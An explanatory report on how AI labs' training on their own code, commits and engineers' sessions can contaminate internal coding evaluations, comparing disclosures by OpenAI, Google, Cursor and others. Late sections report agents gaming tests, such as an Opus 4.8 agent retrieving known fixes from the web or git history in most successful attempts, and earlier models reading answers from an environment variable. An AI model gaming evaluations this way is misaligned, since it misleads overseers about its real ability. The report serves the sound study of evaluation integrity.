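# Contamination risk when AI labs train models on their own codebases

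## Evaluations built from a lab's own code changes

AI companies want to know how much of their own research and engineering their models can do. One way to test this is to take a task the company's engineers have already finished, restore the code to its state before they started, and give the task to the model. The engineers' solution provides a correct answer. But if the company also trained the model on its own code, or on records of people writing that code, the training data may have included their solution, and the model's score would then reflect recall as well as ability.

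Exposure means that the model's training data contained the answer to a task, or material that gives the answer away. Contamination is exposure that makes a score a misleading measure of what the test is meant to assess. Exposure does not always lead to contamination, because a code change may have appeared only once among trillions of words of training data, and the model may have retained nothing useful from it.

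### How engineers change code and how models learn

A repository stores a team's code and the history of its edits. Engineers save their edits in commits, each with an author, a date and a short message. To add work to the shared code, an engineer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows colleagues the edits so they can comment. Once they approve, someone merges the request, and the edits become part of the main version. Some companies keep most of their code in one very large repository, called a monorepo. A snapshot is the code as it stood at one moment, and because a repository keeps its history, engineers can recover a snapshot from almost any date.

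Labs train language models in stages, each with its own data, and a model can be exposed to evaluation material in any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including code. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant with smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning, usually part of post-training, has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs often score coding attempts by running tests on the code, so a reinforcement-learning task can look identical to an evaluation task.

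### From a merged change to a test item

A merged pull request supplies most of what an evaluator needs to build a task. The evaluator restores the codebase to its state just before the merge and writes a prompt that describes the job without revealing the method. The evaluator also hides the reference change, which is the code change the engineers merged (benchmark papers call it the gold patch). The model then works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many steps. When it stops, the evaluator runs tests that the model never saw, and the model gets credit if they pass.

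An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a lab has a data loader, the program that feeds documents to a model in batches during training. Long training runs crash now and then, so the lab regularly saves a checkpoint, a record from which the run can restart. On restart, the loader has to work out how far through the data it had got. It does this with one line:

```
position = steps_completed * batch_size
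```

The line works until a run's batch size grows partway through. Say a run takes 1,000 documents a step for 100 steps, then 2,000 a step for another 50, and then crashes. It has used 200,000 documents. When it resumes, the loader multiplies 150 steps by 2,000, gets 300,000, and skips 100,000 documents that the model never trains on. Because there is no error message, an engineer spends two days investigating a slightly odd training curve before finding the cause.

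The engineer's fix makes the loader count documents as it goes and save the count in the checkpoint as `documents_seen`. Older checkpoints lack that count, so for those the fix makes the loader add up the batch sizes in the run's schedule instead. The engineer merges both parts, which together form the reference change.

To turn this into a test item, the evaluator restores the repository to its state on the day before the merge. In the prompt, the evaluator tells the model that runs with a changing batch size lose data after a restart, and asks it to fix the problem. One hidden test runs the loader through the same schedule twice, once without interruption and once with a restart at step 150, and checks that the next batch is the same in both runs. Another hidden test loads an old checkpoint.

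The model could pass the tests by saving a running count under another name, by saving nothing and always adding up the schedule, or by reproducing the merged fix from training, including the name `documents_seen`. The tests check only what the loader does, so a pass doesn't show how the model arrived at the fix.

Run-time leakage has a similar effect to exposure during training but a different cause. If the evaluator leaves later commits in the model's copy of the repository, the model can look up the fix during the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, describes a case from biology. The task was to pick out which of five candidate molecules bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from an environment variable whose name included "single_true". Evaluators can fix run-time leakage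 by cleaning up the test environment, but that does not undo exposure during training.

### OpenAI's three internal evaluations

OpenAI has described tests on its own code and experiments in a series of system cards. The tests support its Preparedness Framework, the procedure by which the company tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm. In one tracked area, AI self-improvement, they help assess whether a model has reached the level OpenAI labels High, which it equates with "a performant mid-career research engineer". A model that reaches High in any tracked area triggers a report on safeguards. So far OpenAI has used these tests, alongside others, to rule out High in self-improvement, and an inflated score would make that harder.

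The earliest of the three is OpenAI PRs. According to the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI took the tasks directly from its own employees' pull requests. The agent starts with the code as it was before the pull request, gets a prompt describing the required changes, and works with command-line tools and Python. It passes a task only if its code passes every hidden unit test. People wrote the prompts, tests and hints. The launch version of o3 scored 44% and o4-mini scored 39%.

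Factors other than engineering skill also affected those scores. OpenAI suspects that an earlier model, o3-mini, did badly partly because it got the format for calling tools wrong. The company had also fixed a fault that marked some correct work as wrong, and it estimated that the fix could raise older models' scores by one to five percentage points. Contamination would also distort scores, but by raising them.

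OpenAI continued to use the OpenAI PRs evaluation through 2025. The contents list of its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes the evaluation among the self-improvement tests. In December, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) included it again, with a nearly unchanged task description, and reported that the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking.

By March 2026, OpenAI was also reporting results on Monorepo-Bench, which, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), measures whether a model can reproduce pull-request-style contributions in one large internal repository. As in OpenAI PRs, an agent with command-line tools receives an earlier state of the code and a written prompt, and hidden tests check its work. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 59.33% of the tasks on a single attempt, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 54.00%. The 59% should not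 be compared with o3's 44%, because the two figures come from tests with different names and possibly different tasks. The next model, GPT-5.5, did slightly better than the models OpenAI compared it with.

OpenAI then dropped the test because, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated. This normally means that models score too near the ceiling for the test to tell them apart, which is a little surprising so soon after a score of 59%. Scores may have jumped with GPT-5.6, or the practical ceiling may have been well below 100% because some hidden tests reject good work. Saturation and growing exposure are hard to tell apart from outside, because both show up as rising scores on a fixed set of tasks.

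OpenAI included both Monorepo-Bench and the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation in its card for GPT-5.5, and kept the debugging test afterwards. The test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. It also has six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or a faulty training environment that researchers had found in real experiments, with no hint of what to look for. OpenAI chose debugging because a bug can waste a lot of computing time, and because finding one often means searching through a lot of material without building anything new. It expects progress on these tasks to be an early sign of progress in research generally.

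GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reported a meaningful improvement for two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 78.05%, which OpenAI places below its indicative threshold for High. (An appendix to the same card says "Critical", the level above High, where the main text says High.)

The 78.05% score may come from solving 32 of 41 bugs, but GPT-5.5's 50.5% does not match any whole number of bugs, so the scoring probably involves repeated attempts or partial credit. With only 41 bugs in the set, each is worth about 2.4 points. If a model solved 32 bugs but could solve five of them only through recall, its score without those five would be 27 out of 41, or 66%.

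The debugging tasks also differ from the pull-request tasks in what counts as an answer. To estimate how success varies with task length, OpenAI counted any help that would unblock the researcher, including a partial explanation of the cause. By that standard, a model could solve the data-loader bug with one sentence stating that the loader multiplies all past steps by the current batch size. It could have learned this from a chat message or a line in an incident report, without training on the merged code. Those sources are harder to find and remove than a code change.

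A companion test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, offers weak evidence in the other direction. It asked models to diagnose 20 internal problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI reported very low scores: 4.16% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 7.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 8.33% for GPT-5.2-Codex, the best model on the test at the time. OpenAI retired the test in July 2026 after a review found that some of the problems "were not solvable under test conditions". Problems that can't be solved from the files provided can still help reveal contamination, since a model that had learned the diagnosis in training might get them right. Given the low scores, GPT-5.4 and its predecessors were evidently not reciting internal incident reports on any significant scale. The evidence is weak because some of the problems may have been impossible to pass even with the right diagnosis, and it does not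 cover later models.

### What the cards disclose about exposure

OpenAI discusses contamination in its system cards. The o3 and o4-mini card uses the word for run-time leakage, in which a model looks up answers on the internet and so scores well without showing the ability under test. To address this, OpenAI reported several tests without browsing. For one set of freelance programming jobs, it read through what the models did and confirmed that they had not searched for solutions. It also ran OpenAI PRs without browsing, and although the reason was to keep its internal code from leaking onto the internet, this also closed off one route to the answers.

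In the same card, OpenAI also considers exposure through training. One of its biology tests adapts a published set of questions, and OpenAI warns that online discussion of those questions might contaminate the results even when the model cannot look anything up. OpenAI treats another biology test as uncontaminated because it wrote the questions in-house with a partner and never published them.

That argument is reasonable for biology questions that exist only to test models, but not for a company's own code. The data-loader fix is also in-house and unpublished, but it sits in a repository that engineers use every day and that the company may have good reasons to train on. Keeping material off the internet protects a test only if the company also keeps it out of its own training data.

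In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI discloses that two tests of resistance to malicious instructions used portions of the same data as training, and that the scores therefore don't measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

The clearest case is ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but OpenAI believes exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the results. OpenAI reports that in one task, the model received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023, failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that one instead.

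OpenAI responded by building a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra reached 31.5% on the new set. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol got 5.5%, against 81.7% on the original, and GPT-6 Luna fell from 43.4% to zero. These drops do not measure contamination directly, because the original test gives partial credit for intermediate steps, while the figures for the new one appear to count only complete successes. The newer flaws may also be harder. Still, readers learn that the company suspected a problem, why it did, and how the models scored on new material.

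OpenAI reports nothing comparable for the tests on internal work. The self-improvement sections of the cards for o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe no search of the training data for the reference changes or bug diagnoses, give no dates for the tasks, and mention no attempt to find out whether a model could recall an answer without doing the work. The checks they do describe are for other problems. For example, in a test where the model has to improve a smaller model, OpenAI uses an AI judge to look for agents that train the smaller model on the test questions, and scores those runs zero. This catches cheating during the test but does not address what Astra itself learned beforehand.

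OpenAI may well have made such checks and left them out, since system cards are summaries and details of internal code are an obvious thing to omit. Without that information, readers cannot tell how much of the rise from 50.5% to 78.05% on the debugging test reflects better debugging. All three cards list 41 bugs, which suggests but does not prove that the set stayed the same. If so, the bugs were already in use before GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026. Each new model may have trained on more recent material than the last, and that material may or may not have included the company's own experiments.

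### One owner for the answers and the training data

Many people outside a lab can investigate whether its model was exposed to a public benchmark, although they lack access to the training data. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its tasks from public projects on GitHub, so anyone can look up when a fix appeared, search for copies of it elsewhere on the web, and rerun the test on another company's model.

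Outside researchers lack nearly everything they would need to check an evaluation built from internal code for contamination, because the company being tested owns the tasks, the reference changes, the merge dates and the training data. The company chooses which past coding tasks become test items and which repositories go into training, and different teams may make those two choices without consulting each other. An engineer who adds a year of merged code to a training set could expose the model to dozens of test items without knowing that the test exists.

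The same arrangement puts the company in an unusually good position to check for contamination. In the invented case, it could search its training data for `documents_seen`, compare the merge date with the dates of its training material, and drop the item if they overlapped. Outsiders cannot run these checks, so they have to rely on what the company publishes or reason by analogy from public repositories.

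## How internal code and engineers' sessions reach training data

When an engineer merges the data-loader fix, the code is one of several records of it. The engineer has probably opened a ticket about the odd training curve, tried a few edits that failed, worked through the problem with a coding model, and answered a reviewer's comments. The company could train on any of these records, and some would help a model on the test far more than others.

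### What each kind of record teaches

The simplest route is a snapshot of the finished code. If the company trains on a snapshot taken after the merge, the training data includes a loader that saves `documents_seen`, but not the faulty line that the count replaced. To benefit in the test, the model has to connect a description of lost data with a file it was trained on only in repaired form. Some training formats make this easier, such as fill-in-the-middle, where the company cuts a file into three pieces and trains the model to predict the middle piece from the other two. If the middle piece contains the counting code, the model is trained to write the fix in the right place. A snapshot from before the merge contains the bug, so it can teach the model how the loader works without showing it the fix.

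Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. In a footnote to its announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's in-house test. CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions in Cursor's tool, presumably including some in which Cursor engineers were working on Cursor itself. The company left out the model's CursorBench score, said the exact impact was unclear, and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

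Removing the snapshot from later training sets does not undo what an existing model learned from it. According to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, the company built Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further, so Grok 4.6 started with whatever Grok 4.5 had learned. Cursor lists Grok 4.6 at up to 41.4% on the CursorBench 4.0 leaderboard, with no caveat about the snapshot. Version 4.0 introduced new tasks, which may have solved the problem, but the leaderboard does not show how many of them come from Cursor's own code.

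A commit history records each change to the code, so the company can turn each commit into a training example, with the old code and the commit message as input and the edit as output. In the invented case, the input would be the faulty loader with a message like "Stop losing data on restart when batch size changes", and the output would be the reference change. The evaluator builds the test item from the same old and new code, with a prompt in place of the commit message. Of all the routes, this one is the closest to training on the test question and its answer.

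Tickets, code reviews and design documents contain less code and more explanation. A ticket that states the cause of the data-loader bug would be enough to solve it as a debugging task. A review can reveal what a hidden test checks. Suppose the engineer's first version handled only new checkpoints, and a colleague commented that it would break on old ones. The evaluator's prompt does not mention old checkpoints, but one of the hidden tests loads one. A model trained on the review would have a reason to cover that case.

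A session log can reveal more than any of these because it records the search as well as the result. The engineer describes a symptom, the coding model opens some files and proposes a wrong fix, the tests fail, and eventually they find the right line. An agent goes through similar steps in an evaluation, so training on the log could teach a model where to look and which explanations to rule out, as well as the final edit. Logs are also harder to trace than commits. An engineer may reach the correct diagnosis in one session, abandon the session, and write the fix by hand a week later, leaving nothing to link the session to the merged change.

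Sessions can also carry code that the company otherwise keeps out of training. Help Net Security's *GitHub jumps on the bandwagon and will use your data* reports that GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", but may train on what its Copilot assistant processes during use, unless the user has opted out. A private file can therefore reach the training data through a session in which someone edits it.

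How much a model learns from a session depends on which parts of the log the company uses. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) describes a fairly narrow use of Copilot conversations. The company took users' prompts and the accompanying context as starting points for reinforcement learning, removed records of tool use, and did not train the model to imitate the logged responses. In the data loader session, this would remove the file searches and test runs but leave any diagnosis that the engineer had typed into the prompt.

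Reinforcement-learning tasks built from merged changes can teach a model an answer without showing it the reference change. If the data-loader bug is one of the tasks, the model may attempt it dozens of times, and training reinforces whichever attempts pass the tests. The model could learn a reliable solution that shares no line with the engineers' fix, and a search of the training data for `documents_seen` would then find nothing. Microsoft generates software-engineering tasks at scale, and its list of synthetic datasets includes "Repo Commit Sampling" and "SWE Bench (Train/Hard)". The only code repositories it names as sources are public, so this is evidence of the technique but not of its use on a company's internal changes.

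Finally, internal code can become public when a lab releases the loader as open source or an engineer reuses the function in a public project. Web crawlers can then bring the fix into the lab's training data, even if the lab excluded the original repository, and into other labs' data too. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) lists pull requests and commit histories as well as code files among the crawled material, so crawling a published repository could also collect its before-and-after pairs and discussions. Unlike the Cursor snapshot, which is a disclosed event, the leak of a lab's test items by this route is an inference from what crawlers collect.

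### Google's training on its engineers' activity

Google has described its use of several of these routes in detail, beginning with *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023). It introduced DIDACT, a method for training models on the process of writing software as well as on the finished code. Google's tools had logged every operation on its code for decades, so in principle the company could replay its monorepo's development one edit or compilation at a time.

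DIDACT turns those logs into training examples, each with a state, such as a code file; an intent, such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment; and the action the engineer took in response. The second half of the data-loader fix would become an example with the loader file as the state, the comment about old checkpoints as the intent, and the edit that adds up the scheduled batch sizes as the action. Google used the method to build internal tools for repairing failed builds, resolving review comments and predicting tips.

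The model could also use an engineer's recent edits to predict the next one. When Maniatis and Tarlow started it from a blank file and repeatedly asked for the next edit, it wrote a bare working program and then added functions one by one, much as a developer would. A model that learns from sequences of edits could learn the steps that led to a fix as well as the fix itself.

Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023) report in *Resolving code review comments with ML* that the training set for Google's early review-comment tool included all the unrestricted code in the monorepo used to build Google's most recent software, along with previous versions. They then tuned the model on reviewed changes, the reviewers' comments, and the edits engineers made to resolve those comments.

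Their results also allow a rough check for contamination. On past comments, the model could offer edits for 52% when set so that half of its edits were correct. After launch, it made suggestions for around half of relevant new comments, and code authors applied 40% to 50% of the edits they previewed. If the model had been recalling answers to the past comments, its edits should have done clearly worse on the new ones, but they did at most a little worse. However, authors previewed only a minority of the suggestions, and they may have applied edits that differed from what they would have written, so this check would catch only a large effect.

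By 2024, Google was also tuning its code-completion models on logs of suggestions that engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected, according to *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024). Corrections are especially informative because they pair a model's mistake with the engineer's repair. Chandra and Tabachnyk also announced plans to combine the DIDACT data with Gemini, Google's main family of models.

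### Gemini for Google

That plan led to Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini for the company's own engineers. Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* how they trained it on roughly a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of internal data. They added this data towards the end of pretraining and used more internal data in post-training.

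The data covers most of the routes described above. In an illustrative mix from Kini and colleagues, code written by Google developers makes up 25%, timelines of engineers' activity 23%, issues and their fixes 22%, and code changes 20%. Production logs and written knowledge, such as design documents and an internal question-and-answer site, make up 5% each.

One of the formats closely resembles a pull-request evaluation. The model receives the original code and the engineer's description of a change, and learns to predict the change that the engineer submitted. In the paper's notation, with Δ for the edit, the model learns

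P(Δ | Code_original, Instruction)

Kini and colleagues also restrict the training signal to the tokens that an edit modifies, so the model learns to predict only the edit, which is the part an evaluator would hide.

For build failures, the researchers reconstructed an engineer's session as a series of file snapshots. If the build fails at the second snapshot and succeeds at the fifth, the error message becomes the question and the difference between the two snapshots becomes the answer. This gave them millions of examples without manual labelling. For another dataset, they took finished changes and generated a plausible series of searches, file visits and reasoning steps that could have led to each one. These were, in effect, artificial session logs for changes that may never have had real ones. This dataset later turned out to interfere with the model's ability to call tools.

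Kini and colleagues used logs from Google's code editor and chatbots in post-training. The logs included engineers' instructions, the model's output, and whether the engineers accepted, rejected or rewrote that output. Employees reviewed and refined this material by hand.

The paper gives little detail on how the researchers kept test material separate. They held out a representative subset of each post-training dataset for evaluation but describe no split by date. The code change behind a held-out example could still appear in the trillion tokens used for earlier training. If Google held out a logged request to fix the data loader, for example, the finished loader could still have been in the code data, the fix in the code changes, and the reviewer's comment in the review data. Google may have removed such overlaps, but the paper mentions no check for them.

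The offline results show no sign of large-scale recall. In relative terms, the customised model scored 5% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an internal benchmark called Google SWE Tasks, 4% higher on internal code transformations, and 5% higher on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If the model had been reproducing past changes, its gains on internal tasks should have been much larger than its gain on public ones. The comparison is loose because Kini and colleagues publish only relative scores, and the internal tasks may be newer than the training data or may leave less room for improvement.

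Training on internal data made a clearer difference in daily work. In September 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 29,000 Google developers to either the customised model, Gemini for Google, or ordinary Gemini, without telling them which, and analysed seven working days of use, mostly agentic coding. Developers using the customised model averaged 23% fewer iterations per turn, which the researchers interpret as less back-and-forth to get what the developer wanted. The share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was about 17% higher, and developers submitted 11% to 14% more changes made with the agent. They were only about 4.5% more likely to accept a given block of code.

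The blinding was imperfect. Some developers in the control group noticed that their model had got worse, and some got around the experiment to get the customised model back. This probably makes the quality difference more believable but the exact percentages less reliable.

These gains are unlikely to come from recalled answers, because the developers were mostly doing work that did not exist when Google trained the model. They more likely come from knowledge of Google's libraries and conventions. Ordinary Gemini, for example, needed many more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. Any lab that writes a lot of its own software could hope for a similar benefit, so it has a good reason to train on the same repositories that supply its test items.

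Customisation can also make a model worse at other coding tasks. When Kini and colleagues first trained a fully pretrained Gemini on the internal data, its score on competitive coding problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. They recovered most of the loss, reaching 12.0%, by starting from an earlier point in pretraining and mixing in some of the original data. This gives a company some reason to keep a model like this separate from the one it sells.

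Secrecy is another reason. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (April 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Google was training coding models on its private codebase for internal use, and that models trained on that code cannot be released to the public. If so, a score on Google's internal tasks could mean quite different things depending on whether Google tested the public model or the internal one.

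### What companies disclose under the EU AI Act

For the other labs, much of the public evidence comes from the summaries of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish. Providers must use an official template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The template covers public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled material, user data, synthetic data (AI-generated material), and any other sources.

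The form for the public summary of training content is poorly suited to questions about internal code. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the law aims to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and that it calls for broad coverage instead of technical detail. A company's own repository rarely belongs to anyone else, and it would most naturally be listed under "other sources".

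Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes closest to describing the session route. Under user data, the company states that it may include data derived from employees' use of internal-only model versions. It does not specify the use, but coding is an obvious candidate. Android Authority reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in 2026 that AI creates nearly all of the company's code. If Anthropic trained a model on a large share of the sessions behind that code, they could expose it to many recent changes even if its training data included no repository.

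Anthropic does not mention internal repositories in the summary, and under other sources it lists only printed texts it had acquired. But on a separate page about personal data in training, it lists "data we generate internally" as a source. It also says it may use the same material at more than one stage of training and again for newer models.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is less specific about employees. OpenAI may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, depending on users' settings, and it also uses data that it and its vendors create. The company says it did not train Astra on interactions with Astra itself. If employees count as users, that would rule out their sessions with early versions of Astra, but not with older models. OpenAI does not say whether it trained Astra on its internal repositories.

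Microsoft comes closest to denying that it trains on its own code. In the summaries for both of its MAI-Code models, it answers "no" when asked about sources outside the five main categories, which seems to exclude its own repositories. However, Help Net Security reports that Mario Rodriguez, the chief product officer of Microsoft-owned GitHub, told users that the company was already training models on interaction data from Microsoft and would add data from GitHub's employees. Rodriguez did not name the models in that statement. For the MAI-Code models, Microsoft lists only users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans as sources of interaction data.

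If a lab's public training summary does not mention internal code, that is only weak evidence that the code stayed out of training. Grok 4.5 is the one case where outsiders can compare a summary with a known exposure, because Cursor has disclosed what went into the model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, refers to "internally generated data" but does not mention Cursor, even though Cursor reports that the training included trillions of tokens of its data. In the August revision, SpaceXAI added anonymised Cursor workflow data, but only as part of the extra training for Grok 4.6. Neither version mentions the snapshot of Cursor's codebase.

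| Company | Confirmed | Possible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Trained Gemini for Google on internal code, changes, reviews, design documents and session data | Recall raises scores on its internal benchmarks | Dates of the benchmark tasks; whether any internal code reaches public Gemini models |
| Anthropic | Trained Claude Opus 5 on some user interactions | Employees' coding sessions with internal models | Whether it trains on internal repositories, reviews or tickets |
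| OpenAI | Trained GPT-6 Astra on user data from its products and on data it created | Employees' Codex sessions | Whether it trains on internal repositories or experiment records |
| Microsoft | Trained MAI-Code models on public pull requests and Copilot prompts; uses its employees' interaction data for some model training | Employees' data in MAI-Code models | Which models used the employees' data |
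| SpaceXAI and Cursor | A snapshot of Cursor's codebase in Grok 4.5 | Lasting effects in Grok 4.6 | Size of the advantage; whether SpaceXAI's own repositories went in |

Outside researchers give most of the large companies' summaries mediocre marks. Blankvoort and colleagues devised a scheme that uses 242 metrics to grade each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it). On the website that applies the scheme, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. Both MAI-Code models get a C+ and a C. The template does allow a good summary, since the small developer Pleias earned an A+ on both counts for one of its own.

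Meta's summary for its model Muse Spark, which the company revised in July 2026, also gets a C and a D+. In AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), the summary as a whole scores lowest on accessibility (34.62), which reflects how easily readers can obtain and navigate it.

The grades are a poor guide to exposure. Grok 4.5 received a C for usefulness, a higher grade than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, even though its summary left out the Cursor snapshot. Companies earn better grades by filling in the form well, and the form has no direct question about their own code.

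The EU began enforcing the summary requirement on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab found 80 summaries and, in a preliminary count, listed 46 models that needed one but had none it could find. Those 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two models for which OpenAI reported a meaningful improvement on its internal debugging test.

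## Knowing the codebase versus having seen the answer

When a lab trains a model on its own repositories, the model may learn both how the lab's code works and the fixes to particular bugs. Either kind of knowledge can raise its score on tasks from those repositories. Whether the higher score is misleading depends on what the lab wants to find out.

### Two questions a score can answer

The lab may want to know how well the model works in code it has never seen. Outside customers and anyone comparing models from different companies would also want to know this. Or the lab may want to know how much of its own work over the next month could be done by the version of the model its engineers will use. Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's for AI self-improvement are closer to this second question, because they concern what AI could contribute to the company's own research.

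Codebase familiarity is knowledge of a repository's structure, tools and conventions, but not of the answer to the task. It makes a score misleading as a measure of work in unfamiliar code, but it does not invalidate a forecast of next month's work in the same codebase, because the model will still have that familiarity. Training on the reference change makes the score misleading for both purposes. The forecast becomes unreliable because next month's bugs have no merged fix yet that the model could have been trained on.

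Suppose the lab gives the data-loader task to several people, including a new hire who has never opened the repository. If the new hire passes, that is some evidence of skill in unfamiliar code, but it probably underestimates what the same person will be able to do after six months in the job.

An engineer who has worked at a lab for years knows which file holds the batch-size schedule, and will think of old checkpoints even if the prompt doesn't mention them. This knowledge is an unfair advantage if the lab wants to measure skill in unfamiliar code, but it isn't a problem for predicting next month's output, since the engineer will also use it on the next bug.

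The engineer who wrote the fix will pass a test built from it, whatever skill the lab wanted to measure. The engineer may be excellent, but the pass isn't evidence of that, because it shows only knowledge of a fix the lab will never need again. Some of what the engineer learned does carry over to other code, such as a habit of distrusting any line that multiplies the number of past steps by a current setting. Exposure to the fix can therefore teach a real skill and also spoil the test item.

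A model might train on the ticket discussion but not on the code. If the ticket only describes the odd training curve, the model has learned little that isn't in the prompt. If someone in the ticket identifies the faulty multiplication, the ticket gives away the full answer to a debugging task but only part of the answer to a pull-request task, since the model still has to write the code and deal with old checkpoints.

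The hardest case is a model that saw a similar fix in another module. Suppose the learning-rate scheduler had the same fault as the data loader, and engineers fixed it by saving a running count. If they did this a year before the data-loader bug, anyone working on the loader could have read that fix and copied the idea, so knowing it counts as familiarity. If an engineer instead copied the loader fix into the scheduler a week after the loader was fixed, the copy contains the answer, so having seen it counts as exposure. A workable test is whether an engineer could have known the same thing when work on the loader fix began.

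### Naming the faulty file from the issue text

Public code offers some evidence of how much models have each kind of knowledge. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each model got the text of the report and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and had to identify the file that needed changing. The best model was right 76% of the time.

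That number alone doesn't show that the models had seen the answers, because someone who had maintained one of those projects for years could also name the right file from a bug report. So the researchers asked the models the same question about 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, which are also likely to be in training data. The best result on those tasks was 53%. The gap remained after the researchers dropped bug reports that mention a file path, which would make the question easy.

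Liang and colleagues propose two explanations for the gap. Models may have overfitted to the 12 projects, which resembles codebase familiarity, or they may have memorised the benchmark's own tasks, which is exposure. Newer bug reports from the same 12 projects should help distinguish the two, since models would know the projects but not the fixes. But the paper gives 50% to 68% for these reports in its text and lower figures in its chart, so the file-naming test doesn't establish which explanation is right.

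In a more informative test, the researchers took a file, cut out the functions that the reference change had modified, and asked the model to write them back. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's version also occurred in the real one. The highest overlap was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 29% on other SWE-bench tasks, and 18% on newer bug reports from the same projects. Familiarity with a project should help about as much with its new bugs as with its old ones, so a drop this large suggests memory of particular code.

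Even so, most of a repaired function is usually code that was there before the repair, so a model could reproduce much of it from an old snapshot without having been trained on the fix. The researchers therefore checked whether each output was closer to the fixed version or the buggy one. On SWE-bench Verified, outputs from Anthropic's models were closer to the fixed version by a few percentage points, and those from OpenAI's models by less. On the newer reports, most models' outputs were closer to the buggy version. This is the study's best evidence that the models had learned the fixes themselves, but the effect is small, and the researchers didn't estimate how much it added to any model's score on the full benchmark.

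OpenAI has since concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding ability reliably. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a follow-up test in which human experts give the model a bug report piece by piece, without showing it the repository. After each piece, they check the model's response for details of the task that the prompt has not yet supplied. A long-serving maintainer could guess a file name from knowing the codebase, but would have more trouble guessing the part of a bug report they had not read.

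### Answers that agents find during the test

A model can also get the answer during the evaluation. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of this run-time leakage. An agent had to repair a security flaw in bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code out of web content, and the researchers had left the project's full git history in place. The description suggested that an old flaw had come back. Before editing anything, the agent searched the commit log for issue 56 and opened the commit it found.

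This happens often when the environment allows it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a Cursor post by Jain, used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of past bugs. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts. The agent usually found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web, and less often found a later commit in the git history. In one task from a related benchmark, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the test machine already had a repaired version of the program. It inferred that someone had solved the problem and looked for the fix.

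When Jain removed the history and blocked most internet access, the score for Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its earlier successes, it did so on about 55% of all tasks. Since its score fell by only 14 points, it could evidently have solved most of those tasks unaided. A model that copied an answer may not have needed it, and the same is true of answers memorised in training.

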